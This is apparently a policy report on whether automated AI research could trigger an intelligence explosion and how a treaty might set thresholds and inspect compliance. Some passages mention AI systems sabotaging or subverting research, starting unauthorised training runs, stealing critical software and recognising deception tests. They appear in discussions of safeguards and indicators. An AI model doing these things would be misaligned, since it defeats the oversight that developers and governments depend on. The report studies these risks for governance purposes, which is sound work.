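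AI may also be good at improving only some parts of a model's training. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes "growth spurts" and considers them very likely. It also suggests that progress may accelerate in code optimisation, mathematics and other easily checked work but not in messier fields. This could produce better and better AI researchers that remain poor at, say, running a company. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts more generally that friction and repetition will increase as companies devote more agents and compute to a problem.

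The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to finish a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if each round takes some fixed minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The most extreme predictions, of infinite growth, require the time for each round to shrink towards zero. For example, if an AI doubled its own speed in two years, and each doubling halved the time until the next, the following doublings would take one year, six months, three months and so on, and its speed would become infinite after four years.

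Ord's result rules out only the infinite case. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, and a few rounds of that length could still produce enormous changes if each brought a large improvement. Companies can also shorten a round by improving an existing model through post-training. But some problems must be solved one step at a time, however many researchers are available. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page argues that this could delay a "technological singularity" even after AI has automated research.

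In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden try to combine several of these factors. They give about a 60% chance that, after full automation, software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They take the loop seriously but think its most extreme versions are unlikely, giving about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one.

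### What experts think

Field and colleagues interviewed their 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Seven of the 25 had written papers on the subject, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten were found through personal contacts and recommendations. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Compute was mentioned as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

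The numbers are rough because the lead author alone devised the categories and the team used an AI model to sort the answers for its charts. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion ambiguously, as AI systems that develop their successors faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". But exponential growth has a constant doubling time, and AI software has been improving roughly exponentially for years with people in charge. Participants who agreed that an explosion was possible may therefore have imagined quite different speeds.

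Interviewees offered explanations for the divide between companies and universities. Company researchers see unreleased models and remember earlier objections that turned out to be wrong. Their employers also gain from high expectations, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academic culture rewards criticism, and one doctoral student said academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots.

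Experts can also disagree when they have the same evidence. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop for people from frontier companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, but had very different views of how likely it is.

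They found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Some imagined AI taking over an ever larger share of research, so that a 20% boost becomes tenfold and then a thousandfold. Others expected the share to grow but each advance to contribute too little to the next, so that capabilities level off. A third view was that the parts AI can't do will limit how fast research goes. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the other 10% would still limit the speed-up to tenfold. Finally, progress might keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

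Almost any observation fits more than one of these views. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, some experts saw evidence of limited intelligence, and others saw poor software tools that would soon improve. As AI takes over more research tasks, optimists see momentum, while sceptics see companies using up the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

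The CES table helps to explain why. With ten times today's labour, research would run between 1.8 and 3.2 times as fast, depending on ρ, a difference that imprecise company data could easily hide. With a thousand times the labour, it would run between 2 and 32 times as fast. Measurements taken while AI does only part of the research are therefore weak evidence of what happens after full automation. Experts rely instead on differing assumptions about how research works.

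### Weak, strong or slow to start

If the feedback is weak, automated research would speed up progress without causing runaway acceleration. Dangerous models might arrive sooner, but probably in steps small enough for governments to test and limit. There would then be little reason to choose automated research in particular as the point at which a treaty forbids further training.

The compute-bottleneck objection makes a ceiling on training compute less urgent, but it also suggests that controls on hardware would work well. If a lack of chips for experiments holds automated researchers back, governments can slow them further by controlling chips.

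Strong feedback from automated research would make a ceiling on training compute more urgent and harder to maintain. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates, progress would be almost three times faster a year after full automation, so governments would need an agreement in place beforehand. But the feedback is strong only if AI labour can largely replace compute, and in that case automated researchers could also get more out of training runs below the ceiling.

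A ceiling on training compute might even remove one constraint on rapid self-improvement. If progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest permitted model, then limiting the size of models reduces the compute each experiment needs. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips running at half its peak speed could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about five days, and a company with 100,000 chips could do 20 such runs at the same time. Under strong feedback, a ceiling without research restrictions or limits on chips could therefore leave automated researchers with enough compute to run many experiments.

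The ceiling would be more effective if the best algorithms need large training runs to work well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. If training compute were fixed, capability would eventually stop rising, however good the automated researchers were. Evidence that much past progress depended on scale supports a milder version of this effect. But developers had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs while they could keep increasing the size of their runs.

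Feedback could also be strong but slow to start. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a feedback loop in software from slower ones in chip technology and chip production. If software improvements alone were too weak to sustain an acceleration, it might begin only once AI also helped companies design better chips and build more factories. Revenue from AI could have a similar effect by paying for more compute. These loops would take years, and governments could see much of the construction.

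A slow start could also happen in software alone. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, and no initial jump in labour, progress would be only about 20% faster after a year, and its pace would take almost three years to double. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace would double in under ten months. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure monitoring processors to existing chips would take one to three years. If the loop started slowly, governments that began work at the first clear sign of acceleration might still have those processors ready in time, but a 20% change would be hard to distinguish from a good year for human researchers.

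## How much automation is too much?

"Automated AI research" can mean anything from software that finishes a programmer's line of code to a laboratory that runs without people. A treaty that aims to prevent it has to define how much automation is too much. Several companies and research groups have set thresholds for their own purposes, but they disagree about what to measure and where to set the limit.

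### Five degrees of automation

The researcher who suspects that a model learns faster if it trains on easy texts before hard ones could use AI just for coding help, the mildest form of automation. The researcher would plan the experiment and ask an AI for the script that sorts the texts by difficulty. AI can write most of a company's code this way while people stay closely involved. *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of self-improving AI on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of the company's code changes involve little human interaction.

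At the next degree of automation, agents run the experiments that researchers request. A researcher asks in one sentence whether putting easy texts first would help. An agent writes the code, trains the two small models, restarts the one that crashes overnight and produces a chart. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports a similar account from an OpenAI employee, who said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments as people direct.

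Automation goes further when AI does most of a laboratory's engineering. Agents build the datasets, keep the computing cluster running and carry out hundreds of comparisons at a time, while people choose the research questions. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer to have reached this degree of automation if losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would.

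That bar is lower than it sounds. If output is proportional to headcount, laying off half the staff would halve it. Losing agents that double each person's output would have the same effect, so an uplift of just over 2x is enough to pass the test. Anthropic's engineers already report an uplift of about 4x, although that figure is probably too high.

An AI that matched the best researchers in judgement would itself think of the experiment with easy texts, or drop the idea because it expected the benefit to vanish in a larger model. People might still set the goals and approve the big training runs, but they would no longer be better than the AI at choosing experiments. Under full automation, people would not set goals or approve runs either, and agents would pick the idea, test it and build it into the next model.

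A real laboratory is at several of these degrees of automation at once. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks a frontier company's work into more than 60 tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives. At 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 is the share of its research and development work at "leads" or its equivalent, and that more than 90% was at "collaborates" or higher.

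### Existing definitions

The three leading American developers each define dangerous research automation. Anthropic's definition is in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. OpenAI's is in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind uses two levels, which it calls automation and acceleration. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has milestones that it designed for predicting progress, not as safety limits.

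| Source | Where the line falls | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Tasks |
| Anthropic (alternative) | AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Progress |
| OpenAI, "High" | Each researcher has the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tasks |
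| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Tasks or progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tasks |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Progress |
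| AI Futures Project, superhuman coder | AI does the best engineers' coding work faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | Tasks |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | AI does the same for the best researchers' whole job | Tasks |
| Clymer and colleagues, second threshold | Agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little compute and few people | Progress |

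The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research among the things developers should consider when they look for risks, but it sets no comparable threshold at which they must act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to show how the company follows the code, has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control, but none specifically for self-improvement.

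Google DeepMind hasn't reported crossing either of its levels. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. In October 2026, FutureSearch gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one before the end of 2027.

Companies also differ in what they promise to do when they reach a line. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at "Critical" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic used to commit to pausing if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because a careful developer who stops alone may let less careful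 ones take the lead. This is also an argument for a treaty, which would bind the competitors too.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, is working on guidance for AI systems that can improve themselves. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of an IST series, discusses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

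One way to separate the two is to look for compounding, where an improved system is better at making the next improvement. 虎嗅网's introduction to the subject, *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* ("How is AI learning to improve itself step by step?", 2026), uses this test. An agent called AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and found seven successive improvements to its own software. The resulting version did better on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody has shown that it is any better than its predecessor at improving an agent. Giving both versions the same improvement task could check this. The test would identify the feedback that people fear, but only in a system that already exists, and a laboratory's research might speed up a great deal before any one system passed.

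### Tasks, speed or human control

Developers can test a model against a task-based threshold before putting it to work, but the list of relevant tasks changes. Epoch AI points out that automated researchers may never need to write the summary memos that people write for each other, and that future AI might improve by routes unlike today's research. The number of completed tasks is also a poor measure of research speed, because the few that remain may slow the whole process.

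A line at full replacement of human staff could miss substantial acceleration before full automation. METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research for overlooking this possibility. Anthropic's alternative line, based on progress, covers that case.

Supporters of a ceiling worry about how little time governments would have, and measuring progress comes closer to capturing that concern. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' normal progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year brings an 81-fold gain. The company warns that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

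A threshold based on the rate of progress can only register a speed-up that has already happened. OpenAI's "Critical" level requires a fivefold speed-up lasting several months. Seven months at that pace would bring almost three years of progress at the 2024 rate before the company had to conclude that it had crossed the threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes this objection and adds that the framework never defines a generation of models or "several months". It proposes instead a halt once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months, as measured by an independent body. That threshold would be easier to check, but because it is based on tasks, it would depend on how closely the test tasks resemble research.

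It is also hard to know why progress sped up. A company that buys more chips and hires more people will improve its models faster even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Attributing the change to automation requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without it, and most of the evidence for that estimate is available only to the company.

The third option is to judge automation by how much people still direct and check the work. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. This approach doesn't require measuring ability or speed, and it directly addresses loss of control. But people can approve work they don't understand. Bodkin and colleagues note that even Epoch AI's "leads" level requires a person to approve results but not to understand them. They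 quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

Bodkin and colleagues would set the limit by whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick an important experiment or change, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They would have to understand its design and the code's behavior thoroughly and know the results well, but wouldn't have to explain the model's internal workings. If they failed, work on that contribution would stop until they could explain it, and repeated failures would suspend the group's right to release anything. This would make approval more meaningful, but it would not limit speed. A laboratory whose staff understood everything could still advance much faster than governments could follow.

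虎嗅网's Chinese article *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026) proposes a legal scheme with five levels, based on both what a system can do and how it is supervised. Ordinary research help would face no extra rules. Systems that optimise toward a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and those that form their own hypotheses would face limits on resources and compulsory outside tests. A system that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. At the highest level, the law would in principle ban unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement. The burden rises sensibly with each level, but the ban's effect depends on what counts as supervision. A developer could avoid the ban by appointing someone to sign off on work that no person could follow.

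### What an inspector could see

Companies could at least measure automation more consistently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators and is written mainly for companies, their home governments and independent researchers. An inspector sent by a rival state would find automation harder to measure, as the right-hand column suggests.

| Indicator | What a foreign inspector could check |
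|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Could run the tests if given the model |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and mixed teams | Could run them, slowly and at high cost |
| Whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Only from inside the company's systems |
| Tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour | Could run them, but models may recognise a test |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Roughly, for released models |
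| Staff views on how much AI helps | Could ask, but not verify the answers |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Very little, since this reveals company strategy |
| How researchers divide their time | Only with tracking software on their computers |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Only with internal records |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Only with internal records, which may miss some |
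| Number of researchers and spread of performance | Headcount, but hardly performance |
| How the company divides its compute | Partly, by monitoring chips |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Partly, from accounts and chip purchases |
| What AI may do without human approval | Could read the list, but not see whether staff follow it |

Headcount, the division of compute and the share of spending that goes to compute are the easiest measures to check without seeing a company's methods. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that outsiders could already start estimating the first two from public sources. But all three are only loosely related to automation. Headcount may rise as AI takes over more work, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. Spending on compute also rises when chips get more expensive. A shift of compute toward internal inference would be better evidence,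 but an inspector who sees only chips can't easily tell whether they are running the company's own research agents or serving paying customers.

The more informative indicators require access that even friendly reviewers struggle to get. METR found that Anthropic's account of its automation risk relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for acceleration, and a staff survey. Anthropic would have more reason to withhold these details from a foreign government than from METR, and that government would have more reason to doubt Anthropic's summary.

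The indicators also have no set limits. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading them in combination. For example, it would be a serious warning if AI became more involved in major decisions while the defects in its work increased. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said what value of any indicator should stop research. An inspector could therefore confirm that automation was increasing and still have no grounds for declaring a violation.

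### Where a treaty line could fall

Setting the limit early, at agents that run experiments on request or at automation of most engineering, would leave the largest safety margin. People would still choose the experiments, and a secret programme would still need experienced researchers, whose absence others might notice. But building AI software takes largely the same skills as building other software, so a model that can do most of the engineering at an AI company can also do much of it at a bank or a hospital. A treaty that ruled out such models would give up many uses unrelated to AI research.

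We may have already passed that line too. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's own alternative line applies at about this rate of improvement. If the estimate is right, a treaty with an early line would have to deal with models already in use, which a limit on new training can't do by itself.

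Full automation, at the other end, is conceptually the clearest threshold. A company could test for it by leaving a research programme to its AI systems for a few months and seeing whether progress slowed. But if a treaty took effect only after AI systems passed this test, the feedback from AI improving AI might already be strong, and there would be no time left to install monitoring equipment. The treaty would also allow every model just short of the threshold, and developers could improve those models through post-training until they crossed it.

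The best threshold is probably AI that matches the best researchers in judgement. Until then, the supply of good human researchers limits how fast a laboratory can progress and how well it can hide. After that, anyone with the model can run as many good researchers as their chips allow. But judgement is much harder to test than engineering. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, current tests concentrate on software and reveal little about the ability to choose research ideas. It can take months to learn whether a choice was good, and the results may depend on luck. A ceiling on training compute would therefore have to be well below the level at which anyone expects this ability, and it would rule out some harmless models.

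Other obligations could start earlier, since they are less burdensome than a ban. Clymer and colleagues propose four safeguards, based on a workshop of 20 experts from several countries. Contributors to their paper include researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and Fudan University, so the proposals have some support on both sides of the US-China rivalry.

By the time agents do most of the engineering, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-relevant details of how they train and test their models, and should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. They should also have tools to detect agents that misuse compute, such as by starting unauthorised training runs. Two more safeguards should be in place before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, which the paper defines as the ability to kill tens of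 millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. Developers should quickly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and should have security strong enough to stop both AI systems and well-resourced attackers from taking their critical software.

These are reasonable minimum standards, but Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. The safeguards also work only within one country. A developer that reports a danger only to its own government does not inform rival governments, so a treaty would also need to require sharing these reports or replace them with inspections.

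### From a degree of automation to a number

Whatever level of automation counts as too much, a limit on training compute has to be set in FLOP, which developers can calculate before training and rival states can check. None of the definitions above gives a FLOP figure, because they all describe what a finished model does or what happens to research after people start using it.

To convert a threshold based on automated AI research into a compute limit, drafters would first have to choose tests that stand in for that ability. They would then estimate how much training compute a model needs to pass them with current methods, and subtract a margin for post-training, better algorithms, and errors in the tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar trade-off between limits on risk, which are more principled, and limits on capability, which are easier to evaluate. A compute limit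 is easier to check than either, but further removed from the harm.

The margin has to be large because the same trained model can automate more or less work depending on the software around it. 虎嗅网 describes a system called ELITE that raised a model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, from 60.0% to 85.6% by improving the tools and procedures around the model. The model itself and the compute used to train it stayed the same.

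## How much does AI speed up AI researchers today?

Most published figures describe uplift, the factor by which AI help raises researchers' speed or output on particular work. Treaty drafters need the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance overall with AI help than without it. The progress multiplier is usually much smaller than uplift.

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 4% of the old week and everything else still takes 60%, so the speed of the whole job is

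1 ÷ (0.60 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56 times what it was.

Even instant coding would make the researcher's own work only 1.67 times as fast. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the wait for chips. If a project normally spends as much time waiting for chips as it does on the researcher's own work, a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the whole project only 1.22 times as fast. AI improves partly through better methods and partly because companies train on more compute each year. If the two normally contribute equally, research that goes 22% faster raises the overall pace by about 11%, a progress multiplier of 1.11.

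### Two trials with software developers

The best-known experiment on uplift found that AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with AI tools.

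The measured slowdown is weak evidence about 2026 because the tools have changed so much. The participants' mistaken belief about their own productivity is more relevant, because much of the later evidence consists of similar self-estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but in February 2026 it judged the results unreliable. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither result was clearly different from zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long any one task had taken them.

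The developers' reluctance is some evidence that AI helps, though people in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down. METR has since had to rely more on surveys. In one that Kwa mentions, a wide range of engineers and researchers reported an uplift of about 2x.

### What the share of code shows

AI companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes. *When AI builds itself*, an article from the Anthropic Institute, puts Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

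These shares depend on which code a company counts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and articles later that year reported that this had happened at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputed this. Anthropic's leaders have since said 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80% covers only merged code.

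Both figures measure how much of the code AI wrote, but not how long a person would have needed to write it, how long people now spend checking it, or whether it was worth writing. A developer who lets AI write everything and then spends the afternoon fixing it has a share of 100% but perhaps no uplift. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. The share also stops being informative as it nears 100%, because it can hardly rise further even if uplift keeps growing.

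The amount of code is somewhat more useful. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa estimates the real gain with a standard economic formula:

uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is about 2.8, assuming that AI gives no help with anything except code.

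The result barely changes with how well code substitutes for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to raise output eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they code almost all day, and each hour only has to be about four times as productive. Uplift is between 2.75 and 3.07 in these two cases.

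A more serious problem is that the new code may be worth less than the old. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, someone who spent half their time coding could at most double their output of code, however fast the coding became. An eightfold rise therefore means engineers are producing code they would once have skipped. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes were useful but didn't save four years of labour.

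AI may also write longer code to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for AI helping less with the most important code, which brings the uplift to about 2, though his best guess is 2.5.

### What staff report

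Anthropic's employees give higher estimates, which have risen quickly. A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong relays a survey from the system card, the technical document released with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The median heavy user reported a 2x uplift, and the mean was above 3x because some people gave much higher answers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much on projects they would have been working on anyway. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says staff were informally reporting about 12x by November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

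Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the March figure of 4x were literally true, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and employees who did all their work, including meetings, thinking and writing, four times as fast. The essay calls this very unlikely. Anthropic also expects the true figure for March to be somewhat lower than 4x, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

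A model can greatly speed up researchers even if it can't do a researcher's job. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes an Anthropic survey in which only one of 18 researchers thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher.

Surveys are no more reliable when they suggest there is little to worry about. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to support its case that automated research posed very little risk. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, a poorly framed question and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

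### METR's study of Anthropic

Surveys and code counts measure people's work, so the effect on AI progress has to be inferred from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (published 5 November 2026) measures progress first and then estimates how much of it AI caused.

Anthropic invited METR to do the study (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It may have had reason to welcome evidence of fast progress, but also to prefer a figure below the limit in its own safety policy.

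Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

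Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The scores of newer unreleased models make it hard to explain the faster rise as a single jump with Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit such a jump, with no lasting change of pace.

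When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the index less reliable for comparing them.

Part of the acceleration may also have begun before AI was much help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about halfway through METR's baseline period. The baseline therefore averages a slower period with a faster one, so progress that only continued at the faster pace could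 look like a further acceleration. This might explain some of the 1.9, but it is a weaker explanation for why internal models have kept improving so quickly since.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

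Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material, but it also reports that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders can examine the rise in benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR on most of the case that AI caused it, including METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

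Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is too high, because it leaves out the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

A company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If effective labour and research compute both quadruple relative to their usual trends, software progress becomes four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration.

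The two estimates partly answer different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But the chips were also necessary. If Tadepalli is right, governments could undo much of the acceleration by limiting research compute, without stopping anyone from using AI. METR's redactions make it hard to judge how much the extra research compute contributed.

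### Do the figures agree?

It is easier to compare these figures after converting uplift into a progress multiplier. Greenblatt's formula gives the effect of extra labour on software progress. If software and training compute normally contribute equally to AI progress, and the compute for both research and training stays on its usual trend, then

progress multiplier = (1 + uplift^0.55) ÷ 2.

| Evidence from Anthropic | Date | Uplift | Implied progress multiplier |
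|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Poll of 130 research staff | March 2026 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Kwa's estimate from the amount of code | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Informal staff reports | November 2026 | 12 | 2.5 |

On these assumptions, uplift from AI would have to reach about 7.4x to double the pace of progress on its own. Cotra estimates nearer 10x, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She treats the staff reports of 12x as rough confirmation of METR's result. Kwa's much lower figure of about 3.5x is for doubling the speed of research and development, not the pace of overall capabilities progress. Some of the public disagreement about Anthropic's uplift comes from confusing these two kinds of doubling.

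The required uplift also falls if AI caused only part of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the multiplier due to AI is 1.8, which requires an uplift of about 5.7. If AI is responsible for half, the multiplier is 1.5 and an uplift of 3.5 is enough. An uplift between three and seven in late 2026 would fit METR's central estimate and allow for growth since Kwa's estimate of 2.5 in the spring. It would also mean that staff were overstating their gains by a factor of about two to four, which seems plausible given the results of the first METR trial.

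The evidence from 2026 consistently indicates that AI substantially speeds up research at Anthropic and that the effect is growing, but estimates of its size are much less consistent. The result surprised some well-informed observers. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Trials and self-reports conflict less than they first appear to. METR's first trial tested older tools on people who knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to contribute. It also assigned AI at random, whereas people at work choose when to use it and tend to remember the cases where it helped. Survey respondents have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and may count extra low-value work as output. These biases push survey answers up. The second trial was biased downward because developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to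 do without AI. The true speedup for most people probably lies between the trial results and the survey answers.

Very little of this evidence covers companies other than Anthropic. Google's figure of more than 75% for production code has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that the industry as a whole may be accelerating less than Anthropic, but it relies on what the other companies have published about their models.

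### What would count as crossing a line?

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a limit based on the progress multiplier might work, since one of its thresholds is AI doubling the pace of progress. In April 2026, the company judged that it was "well short of" that threshold. In its August risk report, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

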